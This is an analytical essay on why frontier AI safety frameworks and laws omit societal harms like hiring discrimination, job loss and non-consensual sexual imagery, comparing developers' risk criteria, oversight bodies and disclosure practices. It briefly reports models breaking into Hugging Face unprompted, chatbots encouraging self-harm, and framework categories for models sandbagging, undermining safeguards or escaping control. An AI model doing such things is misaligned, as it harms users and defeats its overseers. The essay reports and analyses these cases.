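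The next change to OpenAI's voluntary framework is unlikely to bring persuasion back. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August post in which OpenAI announced the revision, discusses monitoring models during training, isolating them from the internet and keeping them aligned with human intentions. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations as the work goes on but does not name any.

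Anthropic has gone further and made the separation a principle. It wants the *Responsible Scaling Policy* to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it cares about most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face", and plans to handle any further legal requirements in separate documents. If the EU or California required tests for discrimination, Anthropic could therefore comply in full without changing the policy. The tests would not necessarily be weaker as a result, because a regulator can penalise a company for breaking its compliance framework, whereas Anthropic decides how far its voluntary policy binds it.

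## What reasons do developers give for leaving the rest out?

SaferAI's grades showed that most companies don't explain why their frameworks omit discrimination, job loss and other societal harms. OpenAI and Meta come closest to explaining, because each publishes the criteria a risk must meet before the company will track it. Both also say they handle the remaining harms by other means.

### Five criteria at OpenAI, four at Meta

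OpenAI added its criteria in April 2025, in the same revision that dropped persuasion. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
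- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome on that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The definition of severe harm matters most, since four of the five criteria depend on it. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller risks. The first version of the framework, from 2023, referred more vaguely to death or severe harm to "many individuals", which could have meant far fewer than thousands.

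OpenAI says it dropped persuasion because its framework focuses on a specific definition of severe harm and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It does not say which of the five criteria they fail. The reference to severe harm suggests that severity was the deciding criterion. If so, OpenAI had changed its mind about how much damage a persuasive model could do, because its 2023 framework was also about catastrophic risk and included persuasion.

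OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria, and the two lists are nearly the same. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta has no separate criterion for measurement, but it counts a risk as plausible only if it can describe at least one scenario that leads to the catastrophe and that it can simulate. A catastrophic outcome has "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so Meta has more room than OpenAI to decide whether an outcome qualifies.

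Meta is also more open about what the criteria exclude. It writes that some catastrophic harms may not meet all four, for example because they develop gradually or people can partly undo them. Meta calls these harms serious but leaves them to its other safety processes, outside the framework.

Other developers share this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) justifies special rules for a few risks on the grounds that the effects would be large-scale, that a credible path leads to extreme harm, and that the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. Speed matters because a developer can watch for a slowly building harm after release and correct the model, but correcting the model would not undo an epidemic. That approach depends on somebody watching and having the data, and Pratt and Tanjaya found that companies share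 little of what they learn once a model is in use.

Neither company appears to have changed its criteria in 2026. When OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework in August, it described changes to monitoring and safeguards but did not mention changing which risks the framework covers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Since the July 2025 text, Meta has issued a second version of its framework under a new title. The criteria in it must be older, because OpenAI credited them in April 2025. In version 1.1, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The new version now allows development to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Meta also lists outcomes that it cannot measure without more research, much like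 OpenAI's research categories.

### Hiring bias, job loss and sexual images

OpenAI's framework does not cover the harms on the broader lists one by one, but its definitions are precise enough to apply to them. The criteria can work differently for a model that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group, models that replace large numbers of workers, and a model that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

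| Criterion | Hiring discrimination | Job loss | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Mostly | Only in part | Yes |
| Severe | Only with enormous reach, if losses add up | Yes, if losses add up | Only if victims add up and psychological harm counts as grave injury |
| Net new | Mostly no | Yes | Probably, because of scale and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly no | No | Yes |

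The omitted risks all meet the plausibility criterion. Automated systems already discriminate, people already make sexual deepfakes, and employers have an obvious reason to cut a job when a machine can do the work for less than the salary.

Measurement is a problem mainly for job loss. To test for hiring bias, a developer can give the model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. The result won't predict what happens at every employer, just as a laboratory test of biology questions won't predict a terrorist attack. To test for sexual images, the developer can request them in many ways and count how often the model complies. For job loss, a test can show whether a model can do an accountant's tasks, but the number of accountants who lose their jobs depends on prices, regulation and how much more accounting people buy when it gets cheaper.

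However, OpenAI has worked around a similar difficulty for AI research. It rates a model High on self-improvement when the model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold is based on the value of a model's labour in one occupation. OpenAI could write one for call-centre work or bookkeeping without much more trouble, although it would measure what the model can do rather than how many people employers dismiss.

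Whether a harm is severe enough depends on how it adds up across many uses. If each applicant lost $20,000, as in the earlier example, a biased sorting model would have to harm 10 million applicants to reach $200 billion, the minimum for "hundreds of billions". Job loss could reach that total much more easily, for example if five million workers each lost $40,000 in a year.

But it isn't clear that OpenAI would count these sums as economic damage, because its definition doesn't say whether damage means the losses of the people harmed or the net loss to everyone. The difference matters for societal harms, which are often about who bears a loss. When a biased model rejects one applicant, the employer usually hires another, who gains most of what the first one lost. When a company replaces staff with software, its owners or customers gain at least part of the wages. The economy may lose little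 or even grow, while the people who lose out are much worse off.

Sexual images could never reach the financial figure, so they would have to qualify as grave injury, which the framework doesn't define. If the term covers lasting psychological harm, a model that thousands of people used against thousands of victims would meet the threshold, provided that OpenAI added the victims together. If it covers only physical injury, the images would not qualify however many victims there were.

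Discrimination is harder to fit under the "net new" criterion. Employers rejected people because of their ethnicity long before AI, and companies were already using scoring software in 2021, so a developer could reasonably say that its model adds nothing new. The best reply is that if thousands of employers use the same model, the same applicant may be rejected by all of them, which a prejudiced manager at one firm could not bring about. Job loss meets the criterion more clearly, since no software in 2021 could do a wide range of office work.

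For sexual images, whether a frontier model adds risk depends on what it is compared with. Free face-swapping tools existed in 2021, but a frontier image model could make the work quicker, cheaper and more convincing, and OpenAI's wording takes scale and cost into account. However, small specialised apps can now do the same, so a frontier developer might argue that removing its own model would change little. Meta's version of the criterion also allows that argument, because it compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

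The final criterion excludes job loss, because it would probably take years and governments could soften it with benefits and retraining. A developer could not undo it, though, because employers that had already reorganised would buy a rival's model if one company withdrew its own. Hiring bias also accumulates gradually, and courts can order compensation while the developer corrects the model. Of the three harms, only sexual images meet the criterion, because victims are harmed at once and can't recall the copies.

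Even if OpenAI added up harm across all uses of a model, it would not have to track all three harms. Job loss would still be too gradual to qualify, and hiring bias would usually still be neither new nor irremediable. Only sexual images would be likely to qualify, and only if "grave injury" were read broadly.

### When developers do add up small harms

Meta already adds up small harms in one case. Under cybersecurity, its catastrophic outcomes include large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". In its scenario, AI picks the victims, writes the messages, builds trust over time and moves the money, all at a much lower cost than scammers could manage without it. One of the abilities Meta looks for is running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts with little human help.

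No single fraud victim's loss would be a catastrophe, and the total would build up over many separate conversations, but Meta counts the losses together. Fraud differs from hiring bias in that criminals direct it, the victims' losses are plainly damage, and automation removes the manual work that limits scam centres today. But sexual images also involve people who intend harm, many separate victims and work that automation reduces, and Meta's listed outcomes do not include them. The most likely explanations are that the harm is not financial and that Meta deals with it through content rules.

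OpenAI also counts the combined harm of separate events. Its High threshold for biological weapons concerns more frequent attacks, and its High threshold for cyberattacks partly concerns a greater volume of the kinds of attack that already happen. Many of those attacks would individually fall far below its bar for severe harm.

Developers are also flexible about loss of control. Meta defines it as a situation where people cannot feasibly regain the ability to direct, contain or shut down an AI system, which makes the loss irremediable by definition. Its catastrophic effects are less certain. Meta assumes, without describing them, that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once a system stopped performing as intended, and it tests for the failures of oversight that would come first. OpenAI similarly justifies tracking self-improvement by pointing to consequences that it calls hard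 to predict.

These judgements are defensible, because by the time anyone can describe the catastrophe in detail, it may be too late to act. But a developer that includes loss of control without specifying the future harm can't easily exclude job loss on the ground that nobody can forecast it precisely. It would have to rely on the other criteria to leave job loss out.

### Cohere starts from the evidence

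Cohere considers largely the same risks but reaches nearly the opposite result. In version 1.0 of its framework, Cohere (2025) describes its aim as helping businesses build safe and secure products. It leaves out self-replicating AI and nuclear and radiological weapons because research on them is not mature. That reason would not justify excluding discriminatory answers, on which research is mature.

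OpenAI largely agrees with Cohere about the evidence. It says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a weapon would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It also considers the threat models for self-replication too immature to make it a tracked category. But OpenAI keeps both as research categories, while Cohere left them out.

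OpenAI does not give its five criteria equal weight. It keeps severe risks that are hard to measure on a secondary list and invests in better tests for them, but it entirely excludes harms that are easy to measure if they are not severe enough. Weak evidence therefore can't explain why hiring discrimination is left out, since there is much better evidence for it than for a terrorist building a nuclear device with a chatbot's help.

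One weakness of Cohere's approach is that a company waiting for mature research will always prepare late for new dangers, because nobody can collect evidence of a disaster that has never happened. Cohere wrote its framework in February 2025. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. That was far better evidence of dangerous autonomous behaviour than existed when Cohere judged the subject too immature, although it was not self-replication.

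The two companies' customers may explain part of the difference. When Cohere announced its framework, it stressed that businesses want to protect their intellectual property, customer data and employees' information. OpenAI also has business customers, but its products are used by hundreds of millions of people, some of whom might want help with a weapon.

### What the other instruments require

Developers' second reason for a short list is that other rules cover the harms they leave out. OpenAI made this argument when it dropped persuasion, and Meta makes it for harms in general. The companies do have such rules, but few of those rules can delay a release.

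Usage policies suit some of these harms better than others. A developer that bans sexual images of real people can refuse the request, filter the output and close the account, so the policy can work fairly well. Usage policies work less well for hiring bias, because the developer may see only CVs and scores and never learn who got the job. They do nothing about job loss, since an employer who replaces staff with software breaks no rule. The developer has promised to enforce its policy, but it can release a model without first showing that enforcement works.

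A model specification states aims. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Customers were already using those models, so a model does not have to meet the specification before release.

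The Model Spec still addresses some of the broader lists' concerns. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* found that the rules users cannot override now put more emphasis on protecting private personal information and obeying the law than in the previous version, and less on preventing physical harm. If OpenAI trains its models well, they should refuse requests to illegally screen out applicants because of their ethnicity. A model that marks applicants down for their ethnicity without being asked is harder to correct with an instruction, because it may not detect that it is doing so.

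Meta promises more on this point than OpenAI does in its framework. It plans to publish a model specification, test how closely each frontier model follows it, and include the results in a public report on the model, so outsiders could see how far the model falls short. But the behaviours Meta names are mostly about honesty, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and accepting shutdown, and they do not include any mention of discrimination. Meta also does not set a score that a model must reach.

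When developers release a model, they publish a system card that describes its tests and their results. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the test results for tracked categories and the reasoning behind the decision to release. It makes no such promise for bias, privacy or effects on jobs, so it can add or remove those tests as it likes. A bad result on one of them could embarrass the company, but only after it has decided to release the model.

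OpenAI's framework also refers to a company study of whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. The study is useful evidence on one kind of bias, but it examined fairness to the person using the chatbot, not to job applicants whose CVs an employer feeds into it.

The Hiroshima reports, which the OECD has collected since February 2025, cover more topics. Each company answers a questionnaire on how it identifies and manages risks, labels AI-generated content and handles incidents, and what research on societal risks it supports. A developer therefore has to write something about subjects that its safety framework may leave out. However, it describes its practices in general and does not have to report results for a particular model, meet a minimum standard or wait for a reply before releasing it.

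Responsible-AI programmes are companies' internal rules and reviews, and they can delay a release. Meta requires a risk review for every new launch, which must show that the company has sufficiently reduced the risks and put the safeguards in place. Under its framework, final decisions may also take into account factors beyond catastrophic risk. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook published in 2022, requires staff to assess a system's impact and sets a fairness goal for systems that allocate opportunities such as jobs.

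A reviewer at either company could delay a model that discriminates. But these reviews have no published level of bias at which a release must wait, comparable to OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a review was strict or whether anyone overruled it. The argument that other instruments handle societal harms may well be true at a company with a strong internal programme, but it is much harder to check than a promise in a safety framework, and the company can change the programme without announcing it.

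### What the law counts as catastrophic

State laws now reinforce the narrow scope. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk in two steps. First, the developer's model must materially contribute to harm above the figures that OpenAI's document for regulators repeats: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Second, the incident must involve one of these kinds of conduct by the model:

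- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude most societal harms. Hiring discrimination is not a single incident and is not on the list of conduct. Lost wages from automation are not damage to property. When someone uses a model to make a sexual image of a classmate, the model is under human oversight, and the image is neither a weapon nor a cyberattack. An AI agent that blackmailed people with such images on its own initiative could match the extortion clause, but more than 50 people would also have to be seriously injured in the same incident.

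New York's RAISE Act has a similar scope. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in ways that would be a crime. Amendments then brought its definition close to California's, so developers will face roughly the same short list of risks in both states when the act takes effect in January 2027.

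Lawmakers have addressed some of the other harms in separate laws, which mostly place duties on parties other than model developers. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and will place duties on the companies that supply it and the employers that use it. Discrimination law generally applies to employers. Little law covers mass job losses beyond unemployment benefits and notice rules, and those don't apply to the model's developer.

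This supports the developers' argument that safety frameworks were never the only protection. It also gives them a reason not to widen the frameworks, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and each added promise creates a legal risk. A company that added a limit on hiring bias might be fined for exceeding it, while a rival with no limit would not. The risk may be small while it remains unclear what counts as a violation, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against the promise.

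OpenAI's two documents fit this incentive, whatever the company's motives. In its document for regulators, OpenAI warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from California's law. When it announced that document, OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and said the framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. The framework's additional subjects, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests or undermine their safeguards, still concern severe risks.

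## How much influence do these bodies have over developers, and what limits it?

Developers can explain why job loss or hiring bias doesn't meet the criteria for their safety frameworks, but they wrote those criteria themselves, with little input from the people behind the longer risk lists. Critics and researchers have suggested several reasons for this limited influence: nobody checks whether companies follow voluntary guidance, the Partnership on AI depends on companies for members and money, safety researchers and ethics researchers work separately, and companies attend mainly to harms for which they can be held liable.

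### Guidance that nobody checks

If the lack of checks were the main problem, companies would ignore burdensome guidelines and do more wherever someone held them accountable. Three years after the Partnership released its 2023 guidance, no developer appears to have published a report on how it meets the 22 guidelines. The OECD's online *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* invites anyone who has used the guidance to describe the experience, and its entry shows no examples. The empty entry is weak evidence by itself, since a company could follow the guidance without telling the OECD.

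The nearest thing to a check came from the Partnership itself. In 2026 Pratt and Tanjaya followed up their earlier study by measuring the progress of 13 developers in documenting the effects of their models. They split their four practices into 19 activities and read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026). Several leading organisations were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow to share anything. The public now knows more than ever about how people use the models and what they might do to jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

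The progress on jobs shows that a risk can get attention without entering a safety framework. No large developer tracks job loss, yet some companies publish data relevant to it. But Pratt and Tanjaya worked from public documents and studied only what developers share after release, so their review cannot show whether a company tested a model for bias or paid its data workers a living wage.

The Partnership on AI has obtained written accounts from companies on another subject. Companies and other organisations sign up to support its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered with AI. The Partnership required its 18 signatories to write case studies on how they had applied the framework, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*. The Partnership's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 of these studies, including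 ones by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, the BBC and the child-protection group Thorn. Google contributed to a final round, according to Partnership on AI (2026).

So four companies that publish frontier safety frameworks did report to the Partnership when reporting was a condition of support. The comparison with foundation models is imperfect, because labelling AI images costs little, and platforms and broadcasters had their own reasons to want a common practice. Each organisation also wrote about itself, and was unlikely to pick a case in which it had broken the rules. Still, the Partnership could have asked signatories for similar reports on foundation models, but its 2023 guidance has none.

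Better evidence that publicity changes behaviour comes from elsewhere. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Only the mine operators had a legal duty to disclose, but outsiders could see the numbers in both cases.

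The lack of checks can't explain which risks companies chose, though. Companies could leave out discrimination and job loss because nobody enforced the broader guidance, but they could have left out biological weapons too. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, and the promises at Seoul were also voluntary, yet both companies set thresholds for biological weapons.

### Who pays for the Partnership

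The complaint that the Partnership is too close to companies predates foundation models. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined in about 2019 and resigned about a year later. When it joined, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that governments had to match them with binding safeguards.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had hoped the Partnership would help civil society influence corporate behaviour, but it did not find that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected that members' views differed so radically that their joint work was of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", including a ban on facial recognition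 for mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership could not agree to these.

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes a lot of time and that the Partnership had only been running programmes for two years. She said companies had already made some incremental choices because of their involvement, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes. She also mentioned work on fairness but would not name the companies that took part, so outsiders could not check that claim. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

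In its letter, Access Now complained about consensus and did not mention money. Agreement was hard to reach because of who the Partnership's members were at the time. They included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans. Any position on a ban would have angered one side or the other, so the Partnership produced an educational resource that took no view on whether anybody should use the technology. It had been less cautious before, when it opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

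Some of the rights groups have since left the Partnership. Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the partner list in its annual report for 2025, which still includes the ACLU and Data & Society. The list doesn't include their reasons for leaving, and groups leave such bodies for many ordinary reasons, including lack of staff time.

Companies provide much of the Partnership on AI's money. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft initially supported it with multi-year grants. In 2025, corporate contributions made up 53 per cent of its revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent. The Partnership took in about $9.0 million in 2024 and spent about $8.4 million, according to its tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). The year before, it spent about $1.5 million more than it received, so losing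 a few large contributors would hurt its finances.

Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out rules to limit companies' influence over the organisation. The Partnership's main corporate funding is never tied to a particular project, so a company can't use it to commission a report it wants. The board must have equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, and directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. Each for-profit partner makes an annual contribution, which the Partnership now describes as charitable. An older page, Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, called these payments "membership dues".

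These rules are sensible protection against direct interference, but a company can still leave, taking its contribution and its staff's time with it, and the rules do less about that. Foundations have recently given more, but the sums are modest. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a 2025 grant of $750,000 spread over more than three years. Each year's share is under 3 per cent of the Partnership's 2024 revenue. In May 2026 the Partnership received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund set up by philanthropists.

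If company funding shaped the 2023 guidance, the text should be weakest where company interests are strongest. In some places it is. The guideline on severe labour-market risk recommends only disclosure, and the chart of risks omits the concentration of power in a few technology firms. Lyons had told VentureBeat in 2020 that the Partnership had done no research on that subject. But the guidance also recommends a living wage for data workers and emissions reporting, which cost companies money, and it advises initially withholding frontier models' weights, which was unwelcome to any company whose strategy was open release.

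Dependence on companies may well explain why the Partnership's guidance is mild, but stronger demands from outside also failed. The organisations that wrote to Gina Raimondo in 2024 and those that criticised the Bletchley summit needed no company's agreement to their texts and asked for much more than the Partnership did, but developers did not add those items to their frameworks. Anthropic is not on the Partnership's 2025 list of partners, and its framework is about as narrow as those of the companies that are.

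### Two research communities

Another explanation is that safety and ethics specialists may read different papers and go to different conferences, so a company's safety team could write a framework without seriously considering discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) tested part of this idea on published research. Oduro is the Data & Society analyst who had criticised NIST for putting bias in a separate category.

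One study collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences, seven on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics. Papers mainly about safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

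Only 11 per cent of the safety papers had even one sentence mentioning harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. The share for safety papers hardly changed as the field grew. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

Safety and ethics research also accept different kinds of evidence. About 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1 per cent studied people and 0.4 per cent audited a system. Papers about harm to Black communities drew on participants, deployed systems and audits far more often. This difference causes practical problems. Several papers found that toxic-language filters, and the training that makes models behave well, can harm speakers of African American English. These papers are about the side effects of safety work, but they were framed and published as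 ethics research.

Language models sorted the papers, so the numbers depend on the models' judgement and on the definitions Silva and Oduro gave them. One family of models did the sorting in two stages, and a model from another developer repeated part of the work. The two agreed on whether the abstract mentioned social harm for 85 per cent of papers. Where they disagreed, one of the authors decided, and chose the original model's label in 73 per cent of cases. Nobody read the full texts, so a paper that discussed discrimination only in its body would not count.

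The definitions matter more than the errors. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in developers' frameworks, and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, which made a high figure for ethics papers almost certain. They also did not count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people, so a paper on stopping a man-made epidemic could be recorded as mentioning no harm. The gap between 11 and 78 per cent would be smaller under a broader definition. The counts on race depend less on these choices, since they looked for race in every safety and ethics paper.

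Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of the 2,182 papers covered dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, deceptive models or the control of AI systems, and just one was mainly about biological risk. This counts against the idea that frameworks reflect what safety researchers study. Developers evidently did not need a large academic literature to put bioweapons in their frameworks, so a shortage of safety papers on discrimination can't be what kept discrimination out. The figure of 28 understates the whole field's work, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears.

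It is also unclear whether the gap between the communities produced narrow frameworks or resulted from them. Silva and Oduro argue that frameworks determine which tests get built, and that those tests then influence which work is funded and published, which would make the gap partly a result of narrow frameworks. They also trace the exclusion to the intellectual roots of the safety movement, and argue that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. Counts of abstracts can't establish motives, but developers give the argument some support by adding up small losses when they assess fraud and applying their severity tests flexibly to loss of control.

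The Partnership's working group brought the two sides together in 2023, but the companies' lists stayed narrow, which suggests that separation was not the main obstacle. Perhaps a few meetings are not enough to change what a safety team regards as its job. The employees who attended may also have had no authority over the framework.

### Harms that cost the company money

Companies may focus on the harms that others can hold them accountable for. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for evidence of this in company reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability if they mislead investors.

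Accountants call this standard financial materiality. A company that sells biased hiring software would report the bias if it expected lawsuits or lost customers. Under another standard, impact materiality, it would report the bias because applicants lose jobs, even if the company lost no money. Double materiality means applying both. Supporters of using only the financial standard argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, so reporting what matters to investors will reveal the harm anyway.

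Allmendinger and colleagues tested that argument using 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had done harm, taken from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had company filings from both before and after the incident. In half of those cases, the company had warned investors about that type of risk at some point.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on the system), but for only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms (disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and the concentration of power). In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.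 In the same month Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings did cover.

Among the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds, advance warnings were 52 percentage points more common for system failures than for the other kind, so large companies with long lists of warnings do not account for the gap. At Alphabet, 66 per cent of system failures had advance warnings, compared with none of the other incidents.

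"Social system harm" is narrower than "societal harm" as used here, because it leaves out discrimination and job loss. The picture on discrimination has changed a great deal, as the table shows. Representational harms demean or stereotype a group, and they overlap with the harms in the next row.

| Kind of harm | Incidents never disclosed as a risk, earlier years | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
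| Representational harms | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, unsafe reliance and employment | 76% (before 2024) | 30% |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

People harmed by discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, but no particular person can sue over a decline in reliable news. This difference fits the accountability explanation well, although Allmendinger and colleagues had data only on what companies disclosed, not on what incidents cost them. The improvement also came at about the same time for many kinds of risk, after the release of ChatGPT, so it may partly reflect a general rush to mention AI.

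A company that warns investors about discrimination in a securities filing does not promise to test for it, set a limit or delay a release, as it might in a safety framework. Most of the warnings were general, and only 1 per cent of the matched incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer to the incident. The study also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that matter most here, because they were private and filed no such reports. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Language models again did the coding, though a human coder agreed closely with them on samples.

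Meta and Microsoft disclosed to investors in their filings that their systems can discriminate, but neither has a category for discrimination in its safety framework. They seem to treat discrimination as a legal risk to manage, and mass casualties as a reason to hold back a model. Accountability can't explain their caution about mass casualties, because no victim has ever sued an AI company over a biological attack. Fear of such an attack and governments' interest in it probably matter more.

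Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that public authorities should turn harms to the public into costs for companies. The European Commission can already fine very large online platforms up to 6 per cent of their annual turnover, and competition authorities can act on concentrated power. The British and American institutes that test frontier models cannot fine anyone, and their remits were also narrowed in 2025.

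### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute three product changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement over privacy in Illinois. Access Now had left the Partnership on AI about a year before Meta's decision, partly because the members would not agree on facial recognition. Meta's decision covered only its own service, not police use, but a court case had moved Meta, a founding member, further than the Partnership had.

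Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm are a closer test, because they concern how developers examine models before release. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to harm himself and that the company had rushed its safety testing.

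OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. By then, over-reliance had been on the Partnership's chart for two years and on NIST's list for more than a year.

The Raine case probably hastened the new tests, but OpenAI was under other pressure too. In early August, before the family sued, OpenAI had written that it was developing tools to detect signs of distress, and newspapers were already reporting on users who had become delusional. In September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October California passed a law that requires operators of such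 chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people who are harmed sue. OpenAI also said it had worked with mental-health clinicians on the changes. The lawsuit's effect therefore can't be isolated, but most of these pressures, unlike the lists, could harm the company.

OpenAI also did not extend the change to its safety framework. Neither the *Preparedness Framework* nor the document OpenAI wrote for regulators in May 2026 has a category for self-harm or emotional reliance, so there is no published threshold for test results on either risk. Character.AI changed its product, barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from November 2025. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury in her case decided how much testing a developer owes its users.

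Garcia and the Raines also had a record of the conversations, which most people who suffer societal harm do not. A job applicant whom a model has marked down usually has no such record. A news site that loses readers to an algorithm can measure the loss, but it may struggle to find a law that the company has broken.

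## Should frontier safety frameworks cover societal harms at all?

Critics of frontier safety frameworks' short risk lists think developers should add harms such as hiring bias, which lawsuits rarely address. Others think a longer list would weaken protection against the few dangers that frameworks handle best. The two sides disagree partly about values and partly about what a developer can learn by testing a model.

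### The case for a longer list

Anyone who writes a risk list has to decide how bad a harm must be to go on it, and no test can settle that. Silva and Oduro argue that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. Company staff drew up the frameworks without public deliberation. One of Silva and Oduro's examples is a health algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients for care. An algorithm like that could lead to many deaths without causing any single event that people would call a disaster. Kak made a similar point at Bletchley by asking "safety for whom?", and warned governments and companies not to give present systems "a clean chit" while they looked to the frontier.

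The usual reply is that some harms are bigger than others. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark as saying that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who considers superhuman AI a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination. Extinction would outweigh almost anything if it were likely enough. But OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far below extinction, and many small losses can add up to harm on that scale.

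The bar may be a value judgement and still be reasonable. California's elected legislators also defined theirs in deaths and dollars, so a more democratic process might also produce a short list. Silva and Oduro make a good case that company staff should not be the only people choosing, but their argument doesn't establish what anyone else would choose.

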